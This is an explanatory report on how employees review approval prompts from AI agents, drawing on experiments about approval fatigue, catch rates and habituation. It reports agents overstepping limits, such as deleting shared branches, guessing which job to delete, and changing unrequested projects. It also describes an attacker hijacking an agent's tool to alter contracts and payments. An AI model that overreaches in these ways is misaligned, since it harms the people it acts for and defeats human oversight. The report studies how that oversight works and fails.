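# Training employees not to approve AI agents' actions by reflex

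## What is an employee asked to decide when an AI agent requests approval?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files or sending email. An agent with access to a mailbox can send a reply to a customer, while a chatbot can only draft one for a person to send. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many agents stop before certain steps and display an approval prompt, which is a request that a person allow or refuse one specific action. In a workplace, that person is normally the employee who gave the agent the task.

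Agents of this kind are now common. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork works across email, Teams messages, calendars and documents. OpenAI's ChatGPT can act inside a user's connected accounts, and programmers use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and run software. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined.

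### From instruction to action

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the agent's other parts as external tools, data sources, memory and a planning process. The model cannot send an email by itself. The surrounding software gives it a list of tools, each with blanks to fill in, such as an email's recipient, subject and body. The model produces text that names a tool and fills in the blanks. The software then carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. An approval prompt appears after the model has filled in the blanks and before the software carries out the operation.

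Suppose a salesperson types "Send Dana the revised quote and set up a call for Thursday." In the sequence Microsoft's *Application card* gives for Cowork, the agent first breaks the instruction into steps. It can look up the address, find the file and write the message without asking. Before it sends the email, it pauses and shows a dialog with a preview. The salesperson can press Send to allow this one email or Cancel to block it. Microsoft says a third option, "Don't ask again", allows the email and skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation. The calendar invitation then brings up its own dialog.

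When an agent asks to send a quote by email, the salesperson has to judge whether the message, address, and attachment are the ones they intended. The address book may list two people named Dana, or the quote may be last month's. Microsoft tests for failures such as wrong recipients and unsupported claims, and advises users to treat generated emails as drafts. A preview works well for checking the recipient and wording, but less well for checking the attachment, because the salesperson would have to open the file and know which version is current.

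The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fictional organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate. Nobody in the scenario sees a payment before it goes out. An approval prompt would let an employee stop a payment, but a clerk who saw only the supplier's name and the amount would have little basis for a decision if the attacker had already changed the contract.

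Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's log of incidents with its own agents, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, and others are on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. This is overreach, meaning an action beyond what the person asked for, even if the agent has the technical permission to do it.

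A programmer asked to approve that deletion would see a line of code and have to notice that it affects the shared server. The same command would be acceptable if a colleague had asked for the server to be tidied. Reviewers therefore can't decide from the command alone, and those who check only whether it looks dangerous will miss some overreach and refuse some legitimate work. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer would have to remember the name of their own job to catch this mistake.

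### The common arrangements

Products differ in how much of this they put in front of a person, and most let the user or the employer choose.

The most demanding arrangement requires approval for every action, though nearly always with exceptions. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an office agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, but not before it reads. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. "Always ask", the strictest setting described in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, requires approval for reading as well.

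Codex reduces the number of prompts in another way. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes separate controls for what the agent can technically do and when it must ask. A sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces, lets the agent edit files and run commands in the project folder but gives it no network access. The agent has to ask only when it needs to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and the other 720 would still have interrupted the user under manual approval.

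Under plan approval, the person accepts or rejects the agent's whole plan before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent normally reads files and writes a proposal without editing anything. According to Anthropic, the user can then ask for more planning, accept the plan but still approve each edit, or accept it and let software do the remaining checks. Plan approval can therefore either replace the individual prompts or come before them.

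An allow rule is a standing permission that lets a type of action run without an approval prompt. Cowork's "Don't ask again" is a limited one because it expires with the conversation, while others last indefinitely. A rule for a coding agent can cover a single named test command, but one that covers any command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, because the agent can write a Python program to do it. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had themselves written an allow rule for commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and many of those rules were broad.

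In automated review, a model checks the agent's actions in place of the employee and allows each one, blocks it or passes it to the employee. Read-only steps and other low-risk actions often skip the check. Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026. It is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to showing approval prompts. Employees who use automated review will probably see far fewer prompts than they did a year ago, and a larger share of those may be doubtful cases.

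In the last arrangement, the agent acts without checks. ChatGPT has an "Allow all actions" setting for some connected apps, which OpenAI labels as elevated risk. Claude Code's equivalent disables nearly all approval prompts and safety checks, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the user's machine. Even so, Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

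An employee cannot always tell from the settings menu which arrangement is in force. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", the agent still created an email draft without asking, a result they reproduced at least three times. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and the agent opened Gmail freely. A draft is harmless enough, but the lack of a prompt is weak evidence that the agent did nothing the employee would have wanted to see.

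### Why the prompt exists

An approval prompt is often the last check before an action that cannot be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong client. Microsoft calls approval Cowork's primary safety mechanism and says it ensures that the agent takes no irreversible action without explicit human consent. That claim is a little too strong, because if a user selects "Don't ask again", Cowork can send later emails in the conversation based on consent the user gave before those emails were written.

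The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or are difficult to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. It says designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. By the same reasoning, an approval prompt adds little when an action is easy to reverse. In automatic mode, Anthropic lets its agent edit files inside a project without review, because programmers keep a history of earlier versions and can inspect the changes later.

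Actual prompts follow this principle only loosely. The actions for which Codex stops and waits for a person's approval are often mundane network calls or simple scripts, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. An employee may therefore see a prompt for a trivial lookup and one for a permanent deletion within minutes of each other, with similar buttons under each.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful or overreaching request or by refusing a legitimate one. The catch rate is the share of harmful or overreaching requests that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests refused. Engineers often report a false-negative rate, which is one minus the catch rate, and a false-positive rate, which equals the false refusal rate. The table shows an invented reviewer who handles 100 requests, 10 of them harmful or overreaching.

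| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or overreaching | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The catch rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the false refusal rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Neither rate is very informative alone. An employee who refuses every request has a perfect catch rate but gets no work out of the agent. Approving every request produces no false refusals and is the right decision 90 times out of 100, more often than the reviewer in the table (87), but it misses all 10 requests that should have been refused.

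Ten harmful requests in a hundred is also a high estimate for ordinary office work. If only 1 request in 100 were harmful, the same reviewer would refuse about 10 legitimate requests and have a 60% chance of stopping the harmful one. Most of the reviewer's refusals would be needless, and discovering this would be discouraging.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were fine. To measure what share of bad requests reviewers refuse, someone has to know which requests were bad. One method is to place seeded prompts, which are harmless test requests made to look harmful, among real approval prompts and see whether the reviewer refuses them.

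### Training the reviewer or changing the prompt

Three terms describe how a capable person can approve something they should have refused. Overtrust is relying on an agent more than its reliability at the task justifies. Habituation is responding less to something after seeing it repeatedly without consequence, so the fiftieth prompt gets less attention than the first. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself.

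Many organisations respond by trying to improve the reviewer, on the belief that people can learn to review approval prompts well if someone teaches them what agents get wrong and encourages healthy scepticism. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to build their staff's AI literacy. Microsoft's training module *Explore how Cowork works* teaches users which actions pause for approval and what the dialog shows. For personal accounts, Microsoft makes users responsible for what the agent does on their behalf and tells them to review important details, especially where payments, messages to others or changes to accounts are involved. This advice assumes that users can keep reviewing carefully over many prompts.

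The opposing claim is that such training fails because the prompts are so frequent, so similar and so rarely consequential that people stop judging them. Wang and colleagues write that users become "OK-button machines", and note that one coding request, such as reorganising a program's login system, can set off dozens of prompts. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. The two companies that make this argument about coding agents, Anthropic and OpenAI, also offer automated review as the remedy, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, though that does not make it wrong.

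The two claims can both be partly true. Trębacz and colleagues say that users approve commands they do not fully understand because they lack expertise, are fatigued, or both. Training can plausibly supply the expertise, for instance by explaining what a deletion command does to a shared server, but it is much less obvious that training can do anything about fatigue. If training works, trained employees should catch more dangerous actions without a matching rise in refusals of safe ones, and should still do so after weeks of routine prompts. If the prompts are the main problem, that gain should fade as requests accumulate, and untrained employees should do better as soon as the requests become fewer or take another form. Anthropic's figures give an early hint, with Claude Code users rejecting 39% of whole plans but only 3% of single actions. People evidently do reject some requests, but a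 plan also gives them more to disagree with, and many rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a concern about danger.

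## How often do people approve actions they should refuse?

Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people refuse requests that the researchers knew to be bad. Paid software testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command about 14% of the time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people with no software background refused about 60% of an assistant's overreaching actions when they had to approve every step.

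### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

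Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic counted 800 cases in which the software blocked a command that the tester approved, and 6 in which the tester refused a command that the software allowed. By subtraction, both stopped the command in 137 cases and both allowed it in 110.

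| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the software allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Counting a refusal by either the testers or the software as a block would have raised the total from 937 to only 943. The remaining 110 dangerous commands, about one in ten, got past both. Some of these were probably hard for any person or model to recognise as dangerous.

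The catch rate also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The rate for automated review stayed flat, which suggests the late commands were no harder to spot. This is the best direct evidence so far that people review agents' requests less well the more of them they see.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between testers rather than a measured change in any one person. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position. If testers who clicked through quickly also got through more prompts, the group that saw the command late would have contained more careless reviewers from the start.

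Even near the start of a session, about 83% of testers approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. Fatigue from earlier prompts can't explain most of those approvals. The testers may not have read the command, may not have understood it, or may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and each would call for a different remedy.

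It is also unclear how much the testers knew about software. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but paid developers in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Willison found it easy to believe that automated review works better than constant clicking, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

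Anthropic published the experiment in the article that announced automated review as a default, so it had a product to promote. More importantly, the article gives no false refusal rate for the testers or for automated review. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. Automated review probably wasn't doing that, since it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents in an earlier evaluation. But in the same evaluation it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and Anthropic wrote then that someone who already reviews every action carefully would arguably be worse off switching to automated review. The 13.6% is for average testers in a test environment, and careful reviewers may do much better.

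### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic argues that the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users suggests many of them approve actions by reflex. Its experiment is stronger evidence for this than the approval rate.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and a person who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 requests in every 1,000, so at least 29 of the requests they refuse would be harmless. They would be refusing too often, and their approval rate would be practically the same whether or not they caught the harmful request.

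In general, the approval rate is 1 − (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*), where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful or overreaching, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false refusal rate. One measured number cannot fix three unknowns. It can only set a ceiling on the catch rate, and only when bad requests are more common than refusals:

| Share of requests that are harmful or overreaching | Approval rate of a perfect reviewer | Highest catch rate possible if people approve 97% |
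|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 100% |
| 3% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 30% |
| 20% | 80% | 15% |

Therefore, unless more than 3% of requests are bad, the 97% figure doesn't prove that people miss any bad ones. Nobody has published the share of bad requests for Claude Code, but there are signs that seriously harmful ones are rare. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the company behind the Cursor code editor built an automated reviewer. The company started with about 12 hours of its developers' sessions, but also had to invent test cases because the worst actions were too rare in normal use. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. That figure excludes the many commands that allow rules and sandboxes have already handled, and it presumably includes some needless blocks. Milder overreach may be more common, and the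 97% could include many mistaken approvals of it.

In March 2026 Anthropic put the approval rate at 93%. Within five months, refusals had fallen from 7 in 100 to 3 in 100. Anthropic does not explain the change. People may have become less careful, or the agents may have made fewer objectionable requests.

The 39% rejection rate for whole plans is no easier to interpret, because nobody knows how many of those plans were bad.

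### Approval given in advance

Approval rates also leave out actions that ran without a prompt. As the previous section mentioned, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code. If those are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, then almost everyone who has written a rule has written one that allows practically anything. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some time turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

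Allow rules remove routine requests and leave the unusual ones, so they should, if anything, lower the approval rate on the remaining prompts. They also make click counts understate the share of actions people let through without looking. Current versions of Claude Code use automated review by default, so these figures describe habits people formed under the earlier default.

Experienced users are more likely to let the agent act without asking for approval each time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic analysis of Claude Code, reports that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions behind them used it in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets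 this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption comes after the agent has started, which is too late for an email or a permanent deletion.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so reading the prompt carefully would not have helped much. People write reports when something goes wrong, so these counts can't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

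### Overreach in a simulated day

Yan studied prompts about emails and purchases, which office workers are more likely to see than prompts about code. The 113 participants were American adults from outside the software industry, recruited through the research platform UserTesting. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions as it sorted the inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The task required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other 7 went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

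Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, 44 people worked with automated review, which let 8 required actions run and passed the other 10 actions, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the person. In the third, the remaining 35 people wrote their own rules before the day began. They chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

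People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% under automated review and 39.6% among those who wrote their own rules. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The gap of about 14 points between rule-writing and automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

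Unlike Anthropic's experiment, this one also allows an estimate of false refusals. People who saw every action refused 5.9% of the required ones. Under automated review, 3.1% of required actions did not go ahead, but only three of the eleven required actions ever produced a prompt, so people refused about 11% of the legitimate requests they saw. Participants who saw all 18 prompts approved about 73% of them, while a perfect reviewer would have approved 61%. Their approval rate was far below the 97% in Claude Code, but they still approved two in every five overreaching actions.

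The next table shows how often people approved each overreaching action when a prompt for it appeared.

| Overreaching action | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
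| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Nearly everyone approved the phone call. It is overreach by Yan's definition because the task did not ask for it, but few people would be upset by it. Excluding the call raises the catch rate of people who saw every action from 60% to 68%. Any single catch rate for overreach has this weakness, because it depends on how many harmless, unrequested actions the researcher counts.

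Approving the other six actions is harder to excuse. About a third of the people who saw every prompt let the assistant delete a work record permanently, and about a third let it read private messages. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each prompt, so they weren't clicking by reflex. Perhaps they considered whether the action seemed useful, rather than whether they had asked for it. They also had nothing to lose by approving, because the bank account and the messages were imaginary.

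The poor result for people who wrote their own rules is surprising because a rule such as "never read private information" would have blocked both private-data actions without stopping anything the task required. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, and 23 chose "ask". Across all four categories, participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching requests they saw. Another 15 overreaching actions ran automatically because a rule allowed them.

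Some people also went against their own earlier answers. Before the day began, every participant said what an assistant should do in eight example situations. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had answered "never" to an example later had to decide on a prompt for the matching overreach. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have had good reasons, but Yan did not collect them.

It is not clear why the rule-writers approved so much. It is partly because the strictest people had written "never" and so did not see those prompts. This doesn't fully explain it, because the group blocked less overreach even when the automatic blocks count in its favour. People who have just set rules may feel they have already taken their precautions. Yan also added rule-writers late in the study without random assignment, but the people recruited before that showed the same pattern.

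### Feeling in control

Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported a high degree of control, including those who let the most overreach through. None of their ratings differed reliably between the rule-writers and the other groups. An employer could not have told which group did best by asking staff whether they felt able to supervise an agent.

People also miss problems when they check an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect and sometimes a visible failure. Participants readily identified faulty work when it failed visibly. They often missed the hidden defects and remained highly confident, in some cases because they ran only generic checks and in others because they misread evidence of the defect. An approval prompt for an overreaching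 action is more like the hidden defect, since normally nothing on the screen marks it as wrong.

Professional expertise may not protect people from following an agent's lead. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where several options were reasonable, Claude Code favoured one at random, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. These choices were not necessarily mistakes, so the 86% is not comparable with a rate of wrongly approved actions, but it does show how much an agent can sway decisions that experts are supposed to make.

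### What practitioners say they do

If people feel in control while missing things, they will probably describe their own reviewing too favourably. Their accounts are still useful for learning what they do when a prompt appears, which click counts cannot show. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

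Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look at only one part of the request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). That is a sensible way to save time when the danger lies in that part, but it would not help much with a command that runs a script or an email to the right recipient with the wrong attachment.

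The answers also depend on how the researchers worded the question. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, but Salerno and colleagues think this figure is probably too low because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a faster tool. A third interviewee, with three hours to deliver some work, read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

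However, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. In addition, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never grant it full administrative control of the machine. If people really behaved this way, paying little attention to routine prompts would do little harm, because they would still notice the dangerous ones. But most of Anthropic's testers missed a clearly dangerous command, and many of Yan's rule-writers approved things to which they had earlier said "never". Neither group consisted of the people in this survey, so these results do not directly contradict it, but they are a good reason not to rely on stated limits.

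In the survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's testers were working in such an environment, so an unknown number of them may have approved a command they would have refused on their own machine.

The interviews also include mistakes that no prompt would have caught. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected. The sample is not representative because Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

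### Why one group caught 14% and the other 60%

The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare their catch rates directly. Anthropic's testers had the lower catch rate even though they did software work for a living, while Yan's participants were outsiders, and even though a clearly dangerous command should be easier to refuse than $12 travel insurance. Something else must have lowered the testers' catch rate considerably or raised that of Yan's participants.

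Session length is the only explanation supported by direct data. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 before the dangerous one appeared. But even testers who saw the dangerous prompt early in a session caught it only about 17% of the time, so session length doesn't explain the remaining gap of more than 40 points between the two studies.

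The share of bad requests is a more promising explanation. Each tester saw one dangerous command in a session of otherwise ordinary prompts, while 7 of the 18 actions Yan's participants saw were overreaching. Someone who has just refused to let an assistant read their bank transactions will presumably look harder at the next request. Yan's results give this idea only limited support, though. Automated review raised the share of overreaching requests from 39% to 70% (7 of 10 prompts), and participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, yet they caught slightly fewer overreaching actions than people who saw all 18 actions. An increase from one or two in a hundred to 39% might still make a large difference, but neither experiment tested that.

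The wording of prompts may also matter. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, and showed the technical name only after an extra click. The testers, by contrast, had to judge a command. "Read your private messages" is easy to understand, but a dangerous command may look like any other code to someone who doesn't stop to work out what it does. Yan used the same descriptions in all three groups, so the study can't show how much they helped.

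The testers and Yan's participants also differed in what they knew beforehand. The testers had come to do a coding task, and the prompts interrupted it. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Before starting, they also answered eight questions, five of which described an assistant doing something they had not asked for, such as publishing an update or opening their financial accounts. The questions were in effect a short, unintended lesson in overreach, given a few minutes before the test. If they explain much of the 60%, that would suggest training can help, at least for a few minutes. But every participant answered the questions, so there is no comparison group that didn't see them.

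An employee who approves emails and calendar invitations is probably in a situation somewhere between those of the two experiments. The prompts are in plain language, like Yan's, but most are fine to approve, like most of the testers', and the employee has other work to finish. Neither experiment measured a catch rate under that combination of conditions.

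## Why does approving become automatic?

Some employees approve by reflex because they cannot tell what a command does or because they overrate the agent, and teaching might correct both problems. But people also pay less attention to a repeated prompt, even when they know exactly what to look for. They miss dangers that seldom appear, and on a busy day they may have little to gain from reading the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from older tasks, such as answering browser warnings or reading X-rays, so applying it to agents takes some judgement.

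### Repeated prompts get less attention

People habituate quickly to repeated warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with more repeats. The usual explanation is that people form a mental model of something when they first see it. When something similar appears, they unconsciously compare it with the model. If the two match, they rely on the model instead of looking properly, so someone who has dismissed the same dialog ten times is partly responding to a memory of it.

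Serious content does little to stop people from getting used to a warning. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) found that several brain regions responded more strongly to warnings than to neutral images, but the response faded with repetition to a similar degree for both. Activity also rose in a network of regions that researchers link to mind wandering.

A weaker brain response doesn't have to mean worse decisions. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured decisions in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) by following 102 students for three working weeks as they installed apps on their own phones. Each day the students picked three of ten apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked to charge purchases to their credit card, delete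 their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before starting, and could lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The students refused 87% of the risky apps at first, but only 64% by the end of the third week. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the figure fell to 55%. Too many warnings can't explain the decline, since the students saw only about five a day. Nor were risky warnings extremely rare, since more than a third of all warnings listed a risky permission. Ignorance can't explain the decline either, because in a questionnaire at the end, the students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the safe ones.

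The students probably also approved more risky apps because they learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored the warnings. But nothing bad happened to a second group either, and that group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, still refused 76% of the risky apps at the end. The 21-point gap between the groups is therefore more likely to be due to habituation.

Time away from the warnings helped somewhat. Vance and colleagues estimated that the odds of refusing a risky app were about twice as high when the warning followed a break of a day or more, though the estimate is imprecise. In a companion experiment, 15 people viewed warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Their attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week.

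Habituation can also spread to prompts a person has never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a notification about their score. Most also saw a single security warning, either after the first picture or after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notifications.

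Two of the four warnings looked much like the score notification. About 25% of participants allowed a request for their location when it came first, but about 46% did after 14 notifications. The share who allowed a browser extension to be installed rose from about 25% to 39%, although that increase was only just statistically significant. There was no significant increase for the other two warnings, which looked different.

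The researchers also tested whether people were simply getting tired. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they responded no faster after 14 notifications than at the start. That makes fatigue an unlikely explanation in a five-minute task, though it doesn't rule out fatigue over a working day. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have become more absorbed in the sorting.

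A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment on the same effect. The process is unconscious, so it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a routine notification when asked. This matters for agents because a product often uses the same dialog for every action. A programmer who has approved a dozen web lookups may give little attention to a deletion prompt, even if they have never seen one before.

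A habituated person can also overlook a change in the text. Vance and colleagues' 2018 paper summarises an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) in which people saw a dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its message changed. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers was the same, but this is a coincidence, since that rate measures refusing rather than noticing.

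People do not ignore all warnings, however. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of browser warnings about insecure connections without reading them. Telemetry from 2013, covering more than 25 million warnings, shows lower click-through rates of 70% in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. For warnings about malicious software, the rates were 23% in Chrome and 7% in Firefox. In Chrome, people clicked through the most common connection error most often and fastest, as habituation would predict. But many connection warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites, so some of that clicking was sensible.

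The same telemetry gives another reason to doubt that knowledge is enough to make people cautious. Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 35% of Firefox's warnings about fraudulent websites, compared with 9% for Windows users, though the pattern did not hold for every warning.

### Rare dangers are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* by having people look for a tool in pictures of overlapping objects. They were concerned about jobs such as finding knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms.

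The effect seems to arise because people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity typically reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. A reviewer affected this way would refuse fewer harmful requests and fewer legitimate ones, and might think their reviewing had improved because they were causing less trouble.

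Wanting stronger evidence can be perfectly rational. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, and let *L* be how many times likelier the details on the screen would be in a harmful request than in a legitimate one. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

*L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a missed harm).

If one request in 2,000 is harmful, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 1,999 to 1. An employee who considers approving a harmful request and refusing a harmless one equally bad should refuse only when the details are about 2,000 times more likely in a harmful request than in a harmless one, which almost never happens. If approving a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, details that are twice as likely are enough. Employees feel the effects of every needless refusal immediately but seldom see the harm they miss,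 so they can easily come to require too much evidence before refusing.

The effect also occurs among experts. WBUR (2011), a Boston public radio station, reported an experiment with radiologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%.

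The researchers had selected the cases for the experiment, so neither figure measures how good the radiologists normally are. Radiologists reading a special set of 100 also knew that every case was part of a test, so rarity was not the only difference between the conditions. Still, with the same training and the same images, the radiologists missed two and a half times as many cancers in ordinary work. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers suggest that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

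Detection gets even worse when items are extremely rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players were very poor at finding the rarest items. The relationship between frequency and detection was logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared reduced detection by a similar amount.

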